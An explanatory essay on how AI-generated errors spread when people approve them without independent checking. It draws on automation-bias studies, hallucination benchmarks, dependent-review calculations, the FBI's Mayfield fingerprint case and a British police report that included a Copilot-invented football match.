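# How AI errors spread when people approve them without checking

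## What happens when an AI mistake is passed from person to person

Generative AI systems, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text on request, such as a summary, a letter, or a list of court decisions on a point of law. Sometimes they present false content as fact, which is usually called hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) traces the problem to how models are trained and tested. A language model learns by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text. Spelling mistakes vanish as models grow because spelling follows patterns, but a stranger's birthday doesn't, and a model can still produce a date that looks right. Most tests then reward guessing, because a lucky date scores a point and "I don't know" scores nothing.

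A person usually reads AI-generated text before it has any effect. That person may check it or pass it on unchecked, and the next reader has little reason to think it isn't a colleague's work. An error cascade is a single mistake that passes from person to person in this way, with each person relying on it to make a further decision. Each person or body that receives the output and passes it on, whether or not they check it, is a link in the chain.

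### A wrong figure on its way to a board

In an invented example, a town's library service pays consultants for a 60-page study of its branches. On page 41, the consultants report that visits to the Elm Street branch fell by 12% over the year and bookings of its computers fell by 31%. An assistant asks an AI system for a summary, which contains the sentence "Visits to Elm Street fell by 31%."

The assistant sees a clean paragraph. The sentence has no page number and no hint of a second figure. She has the study open in another window and could check the figure in two minutes by searching for "31", but she pastes the sentence into a briefing paper without checking.

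Her manager sees a two-page paper with her name at the top. Nothing on it shows that software wrote the sentence, so he reads it the way he reads all her work, which has been good for six years. He no longer has the study in front of him, and he corrects a comma and signs the paper without asking for it.

The board sees item three of eleven, signed by the manager. Its members spend forty minutes carefully discussing whether the town can save a branch that has lost nearly a third of its visitors, but that figure is wrong. They vote to close the branch and give up the lease.

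As the figure was passed along, it lost its provenance, the record of where a claim came from, including whether an AI system produced it. The page number was lost first, then any sign of the software, and by the time of the vote the study itself was no longer mentioned. The assistant could have caught the mistake most easily, with almost no effort, but she had the least reason to think that her sentence would lead to a library closing.

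### Rubber-stamping, complacency and automation bias

The manager's signature is a sign-off, a recorded approval, whether or not anyone checked the work. He also rubber-stamped the figure, meaning he approved it without examining the evidence that would show whether it was right. He read the paper and even improved it, but he did not check the numbers in it.

Trust in the machine is only one reason people rubber-stamp its output. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) mentions a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers. Many doubted that risk-assessment tools predict behaviour well but preferred to use them anyway, because doing so lowered the personal and professional risk of their decisions.

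When the cause is trust or inattention, the usual term is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output, or the lack of one, over other available evidence. Researchers who studied airline pilots in the 1990s divided it into errors of commission, such as following a wrong instruction despite instruments that contradict it, and errors of omission, such as failing to notice a drift in altitude on the altimeter because no alarm sounded. The library assistant's copied figure is an error of commission. She would have made an error of omission if the summary had also left out four months of roadworks outside the branch and she had failed to mention them for that reason, even though she walked past them every morning. A closely related problem is complacency, in which people detect fewer malfunctions when a machine runs a task than when they do it by hand.

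Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person does not check contrary evidence that is within reach. In the strong form, the person sees the evidence and follows the machine anyway. The assistant who never opens page 41 shows the weak form. She would show the strong form if she opened it, read "12%", decided that the software must have combined the figures in some way she had missed, and left the 31% in place. Putting the source beside the summary would help in the first case but do very little in the second.

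For the weak form, Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Lyell and colleagues (2017), in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated system. In simple cases, wrong advice from the software increased errors of commission by 65.8% compared with working without it, partly because the students looked up less of the information that would have shown the advice was wrong. For the strong form, they cite Rosbach and colleagues (2025), who had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue, with and without AI help. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts adopted AI advice that contradicted their own assessment. This improved the answer 29 times and made a correct answer wrong 38 times.

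Those 38 cases may not show bias. An expert who feels unsure and knows that the tool is usually good may be rational to defer to it, and Rosbach's team did not control for confidence. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that whether trust is well placed depends on how reliable the system is, whatever the user feels. This seems right over a long run of decisions, but it is a weaker way to judge a single one, because a reasonable decision can still turn out badly. Better evidence of bias comes from another experiment they describe, by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), in which players had to decide whether to cooperate with a stranger. Among players who had judged the stranger very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated when they got no advice, and 44% did when they got advice to cooperate that was labelled as AI-generated. Advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect.

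The definition also requires that the person could realistically have accessed the contrary evidence; Jovchevski and colleagues exclude cases where an unreasonable workload made checking impossible. By that test, the board members did not show automation bias. They had no study to consult, and they trusted a manager without knowing that software had played any part. Once the first person has passed on an AI error, it seems to spread largely through ordinary trust between colleagues, and training people to be wary of computers would not address that trust.

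People can also be too wary of automated output and reject or discount it when it is right, which is called under-reliance. In experiments, people who have watched an algorithm make a mistake often discount its advice afterwards, even when it is better than human judgement.

### Three ways an error compounds

The simplest way for a mistake to spread is repetition. The 31% goes into the minutes, then a press release, then the local paper, where next year's consultants pick it up, and each copy has to be corrected separately. Eldar Haber's *The Invisible Ripple Effect* (2026) describes a real case at the newspaper company Gannett, whose papers took sports reports from an automated service called Lede AI. The same template errors and unfilled placeholders appeared in fifteen newspapers across several states because every newsroom used the same feed without checking it.

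People can also become more certain of a claim without it spreading. Suppose the consultants had warned that the branch's door counter was broken for part of the autumn. The summary leaves out the warning, and by the evening of the vote the chair is speaking of "the established decline", even though nobody has found any new evidence.

An error also grows when it leads to decisions that are hard to reverse. Before the vote, correcting the figure takes one email. Once the landlord has let the building to somebody else, the same correction is too late to help. These forms of growth can occur separately. A misprint in a hundred newsletters may not lead to any decision, while a number that appears once, in one memo, can lead to a branch closing.

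Two terms from forensic science make the point about confidence more precise. *The Bias Snowball and the Bias Cascade Effects* (Dror, Morgan and colleagues, 2017) defines a bias cascade as irrelevant information passing from one stage of an investigation to the next. For example, something an officer learns about the suspect at a crime scene may later affect how the laboratory interprets the evidence. In a bias snowball, the bias also grows because separate lines of evidence start to influence one another. The paper gives the example of an examiner who studies a bite mark already knowing that DNA from the same spot matched the suspect. If that knowledge influences the examiner's conclusion, the court hears the DNA evidence twice, once directly and once through the bite-mark analysis.

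These terms need care when applied to AI errors. The information in a bias cascade may be true, but the examiner should not have had it. In an error cascade, the information is wrong. One can set off the other. Suppose the town's buildings officer hears the 31% figure before inspecting Elm Street and, influenced by it, describes a half-full reading room as "underused". The board now seems to have two reasons to close the branch, but both depend on the same false figure.

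*Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) extends the argument to the whole justice system using the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents. Each layer of checking has holes, but a fault gets through only if the holes line up, which should be rare. Dror argues that they line up far more often when the checkers influence each other. An independent check, in which someone returns to the original evidence without being led by the earlier conclusion, adds a real layer. A check may add almost nothing if it is dependent, meaning that an earlier conclusion or sign-off influences the result. A circuit court in Oregon applied this reasoning in April 2024 when it barred testimony that a second firearms examiner had verified a result, because the second examiner knew the first one's conclusions beforehand.

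Researchers have mostly measured single steps of this process. Dror cites work by Hartley and colleagues (2022), who found that anthropologists judging the sex of a skeleton were swayed by information that had nothing to do with the bones, such as the clothing found with it. He also concedes that research has seldom followed a bias through the whole system. The snowball is a plausible mechanism, and there is evidence for several of its parts.

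### Haber's invisible ripple effect

Haber, a law professor at the University of Haifa, has developed the fullest theory of how AI errors in particular spread through professional work. In what he calls the invisible ripple effect, errors enter when individuals use consumer tools, gain authority each time somebody cites or adopts them, and spread until nobody can tell them from genuine knowledge. He argues that, unlike ordinary mistakes, these errors persist and institutions adopt them.

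Professionals have always made mistakes, but he argues that human mistakes are scattered. One lawyer misquotes a case, another misreads a statute, and someone nearby usually notices. An AI system can give the same invented precedent to lawyers in different firms, and their agreement then looks like confirmation. His best figure comes from programming. Spracklen and colleagues (2025) examined 576,000 samples of AI-written code for references to software packages that do not exist, and 43% of the invented names came back consistently when the researchers repeated the query. This is good evidence that people who ask the same question can get the same error. Lawyers in different firms will word their questions differently, and it is less clear how often they would still get the same error.

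Haber argues that older theories don't account for this. Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" deals with sudden breakdowns in complex, tightly connected systems such as nuclear plants, while Haber describes a slow decay that may never be discovered. Work on deepfakes concerns people who set out to deceive, but the professionals Haber describes believe what they pass on. The closest alternative is the theory of information cascades, in which people disregard their own knowledge and follow the choices they see others make. Haber objects that professionals defer to AI text because it looks authoritative, before any other person has endorsed it.

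Haber's account fits the library assistant very well, but not the manager or the board, who relied on the people before them much as the older theory describes. So the two accounts seem more compatible than Haber suggests. His explains how the error enters the chain, and the older one explains much of how people then pass it on.

The larger difficulty is proving that AI errors spread this way. Haber's abstract states as fact that fabricated citations spread through court opinions and that AI-generated medical data enters clinical protocols, but all seven examples on the first page of his introduction are qualified with "may" or "could". He admits that the effect is hard to demonstrate because most of the cases anyone can cite were caught, and he proposes no formal method for finding the others. He is right that there could be cases nobody knows about, but the lack of known examples doesn't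 show that there are many.

### Do better models make more mistakes?

Haber writes that "the rate and sophistication of errors, such as hallucinations, increase with model improvements", which would make better models more dangerous. This claim can be tested now. His only source for the rate is a *New York Times* report from May 2025.

Later figures suggest the opposite. OpenAI compared two of its small models on a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and almost never declined to answer. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got slightly fewer right (22%) but only 26% wrong, because it declined about half the questions instead of guessing. OpenAI was testing its own products, but outside tests show a similar trend.

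*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual recall that takes off points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. Scores range from −100 to 100, and zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. At launch, only four of 40 models scored above zero and the best reached 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, listed a best score of 33 in March 2026 and 44 in September. For the October edition, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, it removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, still reached 54.

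The claim is therefore wrong as a general rule about error rates, but part of it holds. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the most right answers in the October results, at 68%, with an overall score of 46. If the score is right answers minus wrong ones, as the scale suggests, it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. The same calculation gives Gemini 4 Carbon about 59% right and 5% wrong. Someone who sees only the answers a model gives, as the library assistant does, would find about one in four wrong with the first model and one in fourteen with the second, leaving aside partly right answers. These questions are hard, and error rates should be lower for everyday summaries. But a model that gets more answers right can also get more wrong, so a buyer who looks only at right answers may get more errors than expected.

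The other half of Haber's claim, that polish makes the remaining errors harder to spot, does not depend on the error rate. The number of errors that reach the next person depends on both how often the system is wrong and the reviewer's miss rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer approves. Suppose a system is wrong in 10 summaries out of 100 and the reviewer misses three in ten of those errors, so three get through. Its successor is wrong in only 4, but the reviewer has grown used to good work and misses nine in ten, so between three and four get through. These numbers are invented, and the experiments on reviewers are the place to check whether attention really falls that fast, but the benchmark results don't rule it out.

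The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of people using leading AI systems every week at 700 million or more. With use on that scale, the total number of errors in circulation can rise even while the error rate falls. The report also describes the systems' abilities as "jagged". In early 2026, leading models could answer expert-level science questions and still fail to count the objects in a picture. Newer models may have closed some of those gaps. Where such gaps remain, a reviewer who has seen a system do something difficult has learned very little about whether it copied a number correctly.

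## Why three approvals can be worth no more than one

A document looks safer with three signatures than with one. How much safer depends on how often each reviewer misses an error and whether later reviewers would catch errors that earlier ones missed.

### Multiplying the miss rates

Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of errors. Out of 100 wrong documents, the first reviewer approves 20. If the next two check independently, the second approves four of those and the third, on average, 0.8. In general, if each reviewer misses a fraction m of errors, an error survives n independent checks with probability mⁿ, which here is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If one document in ten starts out wrong, eight in 10,000 are still wrong after three checks, compared with 1,000 after none.

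Independent checks can work well. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* cites a 1998 study by Campbell and colleagues on errors in dispensing medicines. An independent check caught 95% of the errors, cutting the error rate from 5% to 0.25%.

But the multiplication only works if reviewers are as likely to catch an error that a colleague has just missed as any other error. The chance that all three miss an error is the chance that the first misses it, times the chance that the second misses it given that the first did, times the chance that the third misses it given that the first two did. Independence lets us use 20% for all three terms. If the second and third reviewers sign whatever the first has signed, their terms are 100% and the product is 20%, the same as with one reviewer.

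### Formulas from the nuclear industry

Most real checks fall somewhere between those extremes. Engineers who assess nuclear power plants have long needed numbers for the middle, because an operator who gets one step wrong is more likely to get the next one wrong too. The standard method comes from Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, a draft that became a final edition in 1983. It sorts pairs of tasks into five levels of dependence, according to such things as how close together they are in time and space. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, reproduce the five formulas from the 1983 edition and combine them into one. With "task" changed to "reviewer", it reads:

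chance that the next reviewer also misses the error = d + (1 − d) × m

Here m is the reviewer's miss rate when she works independently, and d is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. High dependence, where d is one half, is like having a reviewer who tosses a coin for each document, copying her colleague's verdict on heads and checking the document independently on tails.

| Dependence | d | Next reviewer misses | If m = 20% | Error survives three reviewers, m = 20% | Error survives three reviewers, m = 1% |
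|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | m | 20% | 0.8% | 0.0001% |
| Low | 1/20 | (1 + 19m)/20 | 24% | 1.2% | 0.0035% |
| Moderate | 1/7 | (1 + 6m)/7 | 31% | 2.0% | 0.023% |
| High | 1/2 | (1 + m)/2 | 60% | 7.2% | 0.26% |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100% | 20% | 1% |

The results for three reviewers assume that each is influenced only by the previous reviewer, and always to the same degree. Someone who sees two signatures may well be swayed more than someone who sees one, in which case the reviewers would catch fewer errors than the table suggests.

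Adding reviewers is a poor way to make up for dependence. With a miss rate of 20% and high dependence, it takes eight reviewers to do better than three independent ones. The last column shows that dependence does the most damage when the reviewers are good.

Three independent reviewers who each miss 1% of errors would together let through one error in a million. With low dependence between the reviewers, 35 in a million would get through, and with high dependence, about 2,500.

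The values of d deserve less trust than the table suggests. Yang and Park point out that the handbook documented no basis for them and recommended revising them once data came in, but that engineers have used them unchanged for over forty years. Yang and Park tried to revise them by having students raise the power of a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, their estimates of d ranged from about 20% to 100%. Each estimate rests on one or two students who got both actions wrong, and the same student performed both actions, so the experiment can't show how strongly one reviewer influences another.

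Their method of estimating d can still be used for reviewers. Suppose a reviewer misses 20 of 100 errors when she works alone, and 60 of 100 similar errors when a colleague has already missed them and signed off. Her miss rate rises by 40 percentage points out of a possible 80, so d is one half.

### How confidence grows without evidence

Suppose someone receives a document with three sign-offs. She knows that one document in ten starts out wrong, and she believes that each reviewer catches 80% of errors and never rejects correct work.

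Out of 10,000 documents, 9,000 are right and collect all three approvals. Of the 1,000 wrong ones, she expects only eight to get through. That makes eight wrong documents among 9,008 approved ones, and she infers a 0.09% chance that hers is wrong. (If the reviewers also rejected 5% of correct work, the answer would still be only about 0.10%.)

The page looks the same however the three reviewers worked. If none of them checked, all 10,000 documents were signed and the chance of an error is still 10%, more than a hundred times what she believes. If the first reviewer checked properly and the other two relied on that review, the chance is 2.2%, the same as after a single approval.

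The same reasoning gives reviewers a respectable excuse for not checking. A third reviewer who trusts the two before her expects one document in 226 to be wrong. Since she would miss some of those errors, she would have to check about 280 documents to catch one. At ten minutes each, that would take about 47 hours. She may reasonably decide to spend the time on something else, but the first two reviewers may have skipped their own checks because they trusted her to do hers.

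### Information cascades

The economic theory of information cascades explains how sensible people can agree on something false without anyone being lazy. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch set it out in 1992, and Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt turned it into a laboratory game in 1997.

In the game, urn A contains two light balls and one dark ball, and urn B contains two dark balls and one light. The experimenter picks an urn at random and keeps it hidden. Each player in turn draws a ball, looks at it, puts it back and guesses aloud which urn it came from. The others hear the guess but never see the ball.

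Ana draws a light ball. Urn A is now twice as likely as urn B, so she says "A". Ben can tell from her answer that her ball was light. His is light too, which makes the odds four to one in favor of urn A, so he also says "A". If his had been dark, the two balls would have canceled out, and he might as well have gone by his own and said "B".

Carla draws a dark ball. She can infer two light balls from the guesses before hers, and her own dark one only lowers the odds to two to one in favor of A, so she says "A" despite her own draw. She would have said the same with a light ball, so the next player can't infer her draw from her guess. That player is in the same position Carla was, and so is everyone after.

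If players go by their own ball when the evidence is evenly balanced, one cascade in five settles on the wrong urn, however many people play. If ninety-nine players showed one another their balls before guessing, they would be wrong less than once in a thousand games. An outsider who treated ten guesses of "A" as ten separate pieces of evidence would put the odds in favor of urn A at 1,024 to one, when they are four to one.

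Much of this applies to a chain of sign-offs. Later reviewers see their colleagues' decisions but not the evidence behind them, and a signature can hide a reviewer's doubt, just as Carla's dark ball stayed hidden. In the model, a cascade is also fragile. If somebody shows everyone at the table one dark ball, the next player's own draw matters again.

The game fits less well in other ways. Carla looked at her ball, while the library manager in the earlier example never looked at the study. Players may not open the urn, but he could have gone back to the source, as reviewers often can. The players also know the rules, so a good reasoner understands that guesses after the second add nothing. A board that reads a signature as proof of checking makes the outsider's mistake and grows more confident when Carla wouldn't. The players want only to guess correctly, while an employee deciding whether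 to contradict a manager may have other concerns.

### Pairs at a flight simulator

To test whether a second person helps catch errors, the psychologist Linda Skitka compared pairs with individuals in an experiment at the University of Illinois at Chicago, described in *Automation*, her report to NASA. Forty-eight students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, performing simplified flying tasks on a computer. An automated aid told them when to press certain buttons, but six times it failed to announce an event, and six times it gave a wrong instruction. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map on the same screen were always right.

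On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a partner made no significant difference to either number. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), a journal article comparing crews with individuals, reports the same result in its abstract.

If one student misses 31% of the unannounced events, the multiplication rule predicts that a pair of independent students should miss fewer than 10%, or about 0.6 events out of six. With 48 pairs and 48 individuals, a drop from 1.85 missed events to 0.6 would have been hard to overlook. The result is consistent with a small benefit from a partner, but not with one near that size.

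Part of the explanation may be social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski (1989) in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as alone. The "co-pilots" also had 75 multiplication problems, meant to imitate a real co-pilot's other duties, which may have distracted them from the gauges. These were students sharing a screen, rather than professional crews or people signing a document one after another. A parallel NASA study used pilots but had no solo group for comparison.

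Students who were told in training that they must verify every instruction followed an average of 3.31 wrong ones, not significantly fewer than the 3.84 after ordinary training. Those who were taught about the two typical kinds of error followed 2.59 wrong instructions, but they missed just as many unannounced events as the other students.

### Two nurses and one dose

Children's hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which observers followed 298 nurses through 5,140 doses in a paediatric hospital. The observers recorded whether each double-check was independent or "primed", meaning that one nurse shared information that might influence the other, for example by saying "that's five millilitres, isn't it?"

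Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. The nurses did a primed check for 92.5% of these and an independent check for 1.0% (36 doses). The remaining 6.5% got an incomplete check or none. An auditor who counted completed checks would have recorded 93.5% compliance.

Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between double-checking and errors where policy required a double-check. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the uncertainty range was from 35% lower to 21% higher. This range allows for a modest benefit, but a second nurse who caught 80% of the errors the first one missed would probably have reduced errors more, even though some errors happen after the check, while a nurse is giving the medicine. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every thousand doses.

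When double-checking was optional, nurses chose to do it for about a quarter of doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Perhaps they asked for a check when something looked odd, and their colleague paid attention because there was a real question to answer. Or perhaps the nurses who asked were more careful anyway. An observational study can't separate these explanations.

In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors were already present when the nurses came to double-check, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong but didn't notice the error.

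*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence to say that two nurses do better than one. Only three reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones, so we can't tell from most of this research whether double-checking fails or whether hospitals have rarely tried the independent kind.

### The fingerprint on the Madrid bag

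On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found fingerprints on a plastic bag of detonators and sent images of the prints to the FBI. Two months later, the FBI arrested Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon who had nothing to do with the attack. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, explains how this happened.

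Terry Green, an FBI fingerprint supervisor, marked features on one of the prints and ran it through databases covering more than 47 million people. According to the Inspector General's *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case*, one search returned 20 candidates, with Mayfield's print ranked fourth. Green decided it matched and stopped comparing the others, as was normal practice. His unit chief, Michael Wieners, looked at the two prints side by side and thought the match looked good. John Massey, a retired examiner with 35 years of experience, formally verified it on 19 March. Another unit chief's "peer review" then checked the report's format and required contents, but not whether the prints matched.

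Two more examiners looked at the prints informally, and both noticed differences. One found the comparison too difficult to finish in the time he had. The other was worried about the upper left part of the print but also ran short of time, and he thought he might have mentioned his concerns in passing. Wieners said that this area had given him "heartburn from the get-go", but he accepted Green's explanation that it came from a separate touch. The identification stood even though at least three people had seen a reason for doubt before the arrest.

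On 13 April the Spanish police reported that they had found no match. The FBI stood by its conclusion and arrested Mayfield on 6 May. On 19 May the Spanish police identified the print as that of Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian, and Mayfield went free the next day.

Part of the problem was that the computer is designed to find the most similar prints on file, whether or not the right person's are among them. Suppose, to invent a figure, that only one finger in 100 million resembles the Madrid print as closely as Mayfield's did. If detectives had found him by other means, such a close resemblance would be very unlikely to be a coincidence. But a search of 47 million people's prints covers about 470 million fingers, so it should turn up four or five that similar by chance. A member of an expert panel that reviewed the case told the Inspector General that he had come across 25 to 30 mistaken identifications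 in 14 years on a certification board, and that all but one had started with a computer search.

Having a detailed digital image of the Madrid print did not protect the examiners either. Green charted 15 features that the Madrid print and Mayfield's print seemed to share. The Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes* found that five of them did not exist on Daoud's finger. They were blurred spots that Green read as ridge details when he went back to the image after seeing Mayfield's print. None was among the seven features he had marked before the search.

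It is harder to establish whether the earlier examiners influenced the later ones. The expert panel thought they did, and called the later examinations "tainted" by knowledge of Green's conclusion. Wieners admitted that his respect for Green and Massey had biased him, but the formal verifier was Massey, who declined to be interviewed and had left no notes. The Inspector General found no sign that Massey had rubber-stamped the match and too little evidence that the verification procedure had biased him. One reason was that Kenneth Moses, a court-appointed expert, had reached the same wrong conclusion even though he had no FBI colleagues to please.

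Moses was free of office pressure, but he too knew the FBI's answer, so that argument is weaker than it looks. He describes his mind shifting "toward agreement with the Bureau's identification".

Alternatively, the prints may have been so alike that they would have fooled most examiners working separately. That would also break the multiplication rule, even with no contact between reviewers. Suppose half of all errors are obvious and reviewers miss 5% of them, while the other half are deceptive and reviewers miss 35%. The average miss rate is still 20%, but three independent reviewers will let 2.15% of errors through instead of 0.8%, and nearly all of those will be deceptive. A search for the closest lookalikes produces mostly deceptive errors, and a language model often produces them too when it fills a gap with a plausible date.

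The investigation also began to support the identification that had prompted it. The laboratory did not know Mayfield's religion when it made the match, but the examiners later learned that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody case. Wieners conceded that the laboratory might have looked again more sceptically if the match had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless figure from American advertising. This is close to the bias snowball that Dror and colleagues describe, since the FBI had gathered those facts only because of the fingerprint.

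Wieners also said that he had not had to settle a single disagreement between an examiner and a verifier since becoming unit chief in 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. The Inspector General thought the first examiners may have been very careful, or verification may not have been filtering out much. The record of agreement is consistent with both. If verifiers catch 80% of wrong identifications, then 3,000 cases without a dispute would suggest that the first examiners are wrong less than about once in 800. But if verifiers simply agree, we should expect no disputes at any error rate.

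## Two false intelligence reports: a football match and a ship's cargo

The FBI examiners could look at the fingerprints themselves, but people who receive an intelligence report usually see only its conclusions and have to decide how far to trust the organisation that sent it. In October 2025, a British police force gave such a report to an advisory group at a city council, and in spring 2026 an analyst reportedly sent one to commanders across the US military. Both reports contained false statements from a chatbot, and the recipients didn't know that.

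### A high-risk match in Birmingham

Aston Villa, a football club in Birmingham, was due to host the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. Before a match like this, the council can call together a safety advisory group, in which the police and other bodies advise it on crowd safety. The council remains responsible for the decision because it issues the safety certificate.

The match posed a real danger. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs, describes early intelligence that people in some local communities were calling on others to "arm themselves" before the match. West Midlands Police also remembered serious disorder by Legia Warsaw fans in 2023. Even so, the force first planned for Maccabi's fans to attend. It changed its mind after looking into Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. The Dutch police, the mayor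 of Amsterdam and the Dutch justice inspectorate broadly agree that some Maccabi fans caused disorder there and that some local people responded with antisemitic violence.

On 1 October, a West Midlands officer discussed Amsterdam with Dutch commanders in a video call, to which the force later gave great weight. Nobody recorded the call. The officer took notes by hand, turned them into an email and threw the notes away. The Home Secretary later asked the police inspectorate to investigate. In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, the inspectorate's head, Cooke (2026), could not establish exactly what the Dutch had said or how the officer had understood it.

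### How requests for evidence produced more errors

When British police handle large events, a gold commander sets the strategy and a silver commander turns it into a plan. Bronze commanders each run one part of the plan, such as intelligence. On 7 October the silver commander briefed the advisory group in person. Cooke found nothing materially inaccurate in the briefing except the number of burned Palestinian flags, which a colleague got wrong. The next day the gold commander wrote to recommend that the group review whether away fans should attend. On 9 October the group's chair, who had heard objections to a ban, asked the police for a "slightly more clear rationale".

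The gold commander's reply of 10 October was less accurate than the briefing. The commander wrote that Maccabi fans had set fire to Palestinian flags, that people had ended up in the river, and that the disorder had been well organised and aimed at Muslim communities. Cooke later found only one report of a person trying to burn a flag.

On 16 October the police briefed the group again, without repeating these errors, and the group advised that Maccabi's fans should get no tickets. The Prime Minister publicly called this the wrong decision. As criticism grew, the chair asked the police to set out their intelligence in writing, so that the group could give the matter "a wholly fresh consideration" on 24 October. The silver commander wrote the report, apparently with approval from the most senior level of the force. It contained far more material than the briefings, including a reference to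 a match that had never taken place.

The group had twice asked for better reasons, as a careful reviewer should, and each time it received more false detail. The Home Affairs Committee criticised it for accepting the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for a justification afterwards, which gave the police a chance to strengthen their case. The group also put both questions to the police, whose work it was supposed to be checking. They were now defending a conclusion they had already reached, while official Dutch accounts of the disorder were public.

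### Which errors came from Copilot

Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the report of 24 October and says that there were others.

| Statement in the police report | What Cooke found | Did it come from Copilot? |
|---|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in the UK on 9 November 2023, against West Ham United | No such match took place | Yes |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | The Dutch police said 1,200 | Apparently not: the chief constable called it a "professional assumption" |
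| Over 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | The police had merged several sources and stated the result as fact | Not clear |
| 500–600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, not residential communities | Not clear |
| Those fans tore down Palestinian flags | The Dutch police said one flag; official reports list three incidents involving flags | Not clear |
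| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | There was one report of an assault on one driver, plus damage to other vehicles | Not clear |
| They threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group | Not clear |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss | Not clear |

Cooke links only the West Ham match to AI. One interviewee told his inspectors that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination".

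The figure of 5,000 officers looks like a human mix-up. The Dutch commanders remembered mentioning that number in the video call, but about a match in Paris involving Israel's national team. In a letter of 10 October, the gold commander had put the Amsterdam figure at 2,000. Anyone who compared the force's two documents would have had reason to question the figures, even without calling Amsterdam.

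The Home Affairs Committee attributes more to AI than Cooke does. It saw confidential evidence that some of the "key claims" about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query, and it states that the letter of 10 October already contained material from an AI search. It doesn't list these claims, but it says senior officers later repeated them to MPs, and it cites an exchange about the 500–600 fans, the 200 with military links and the people in the river. These three claims are therefore the most likely to have come from Copilot, though perhaps not all of them did.

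The two accounts differ on whether AI helped to bring about the ban. If Copilot supplied only the West Ham match, it can't have influenced a decision that the group had taken eight days earlier. If it also supplied part of the letter of 10 October, false AI content reached the chair six days before the ban. The accounts don't contradict each other, though, because Cooke wrote five weeks before the committee published its report, called his views preliminary and warned that new information was still arriving.

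The committee had more evidence, so it is probably right that some AI content came first. It is much harder to show that this content changed the outcome. The police left the letter's errors out of their briefing on 16 October, although Cooke thinks the commanders would still have had them in mind. The police also had other reasons for their advice, including the likelihood of large protests. However, a review by the UK Football Policing Unit, a national police body, called the force's view of Amsterdam the "tipping point". If that view was wrong, its errors mattered, but at least some of them had nothing to do with a chatbot.

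The West Ham match is the clearest hallucination on the list and probably the least harmful, because it implies nothing about how the fans behave. It mainly shows how little checking took place. Anyone can look up a match between two professional clubs in about a minute, but neither the silver commander nor whoever approved his report caught the error.

The river claim is a worse error and harder to catch. Someone did end up in the water, so a quick search would seem to confirm the claim. A reviewer would have to read a Dutch account closely to discover that the report had swapped attacker and victim.

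### The checks that the police skipped

West Midlands Police had a dedicated intelligence structure to validate such material. Cooke found that some of the report's contents had never passed through it and that the bronze commander for intelligence had taken no part in preparing the report. As a result, the people best placed to ask where each claim came from had no chance to do so. The force had also asked only the Dutch police about Maccabi's fans, although the club had played more recently in other European countries.

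The Home Affairs Committee saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that officers did not at first tell the chief constable about it. An officer who uses a tool without authorisation has a reason to keep quiet about where a claim came from, so a ban on AI tools may not stop officers from using them and may leave colleagues unaware that a claim came from one. Neither inquiry showed that this was why the officers here did not disclose it.

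Both inquiries found confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and accept evidence that fits existing beliefs. In Cooke's view, it influenced both what the police told the group and how strongly they put it. His list of errors supports this, though it is only a selection and so isn't proof. Apart from the West Ham match, all seven errors make the disorder look worse or the Maccabi fans more dangerous, whereas carelessness alone should have produced some errors in the fans' favour. Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism or malign intent had influenced any officer.

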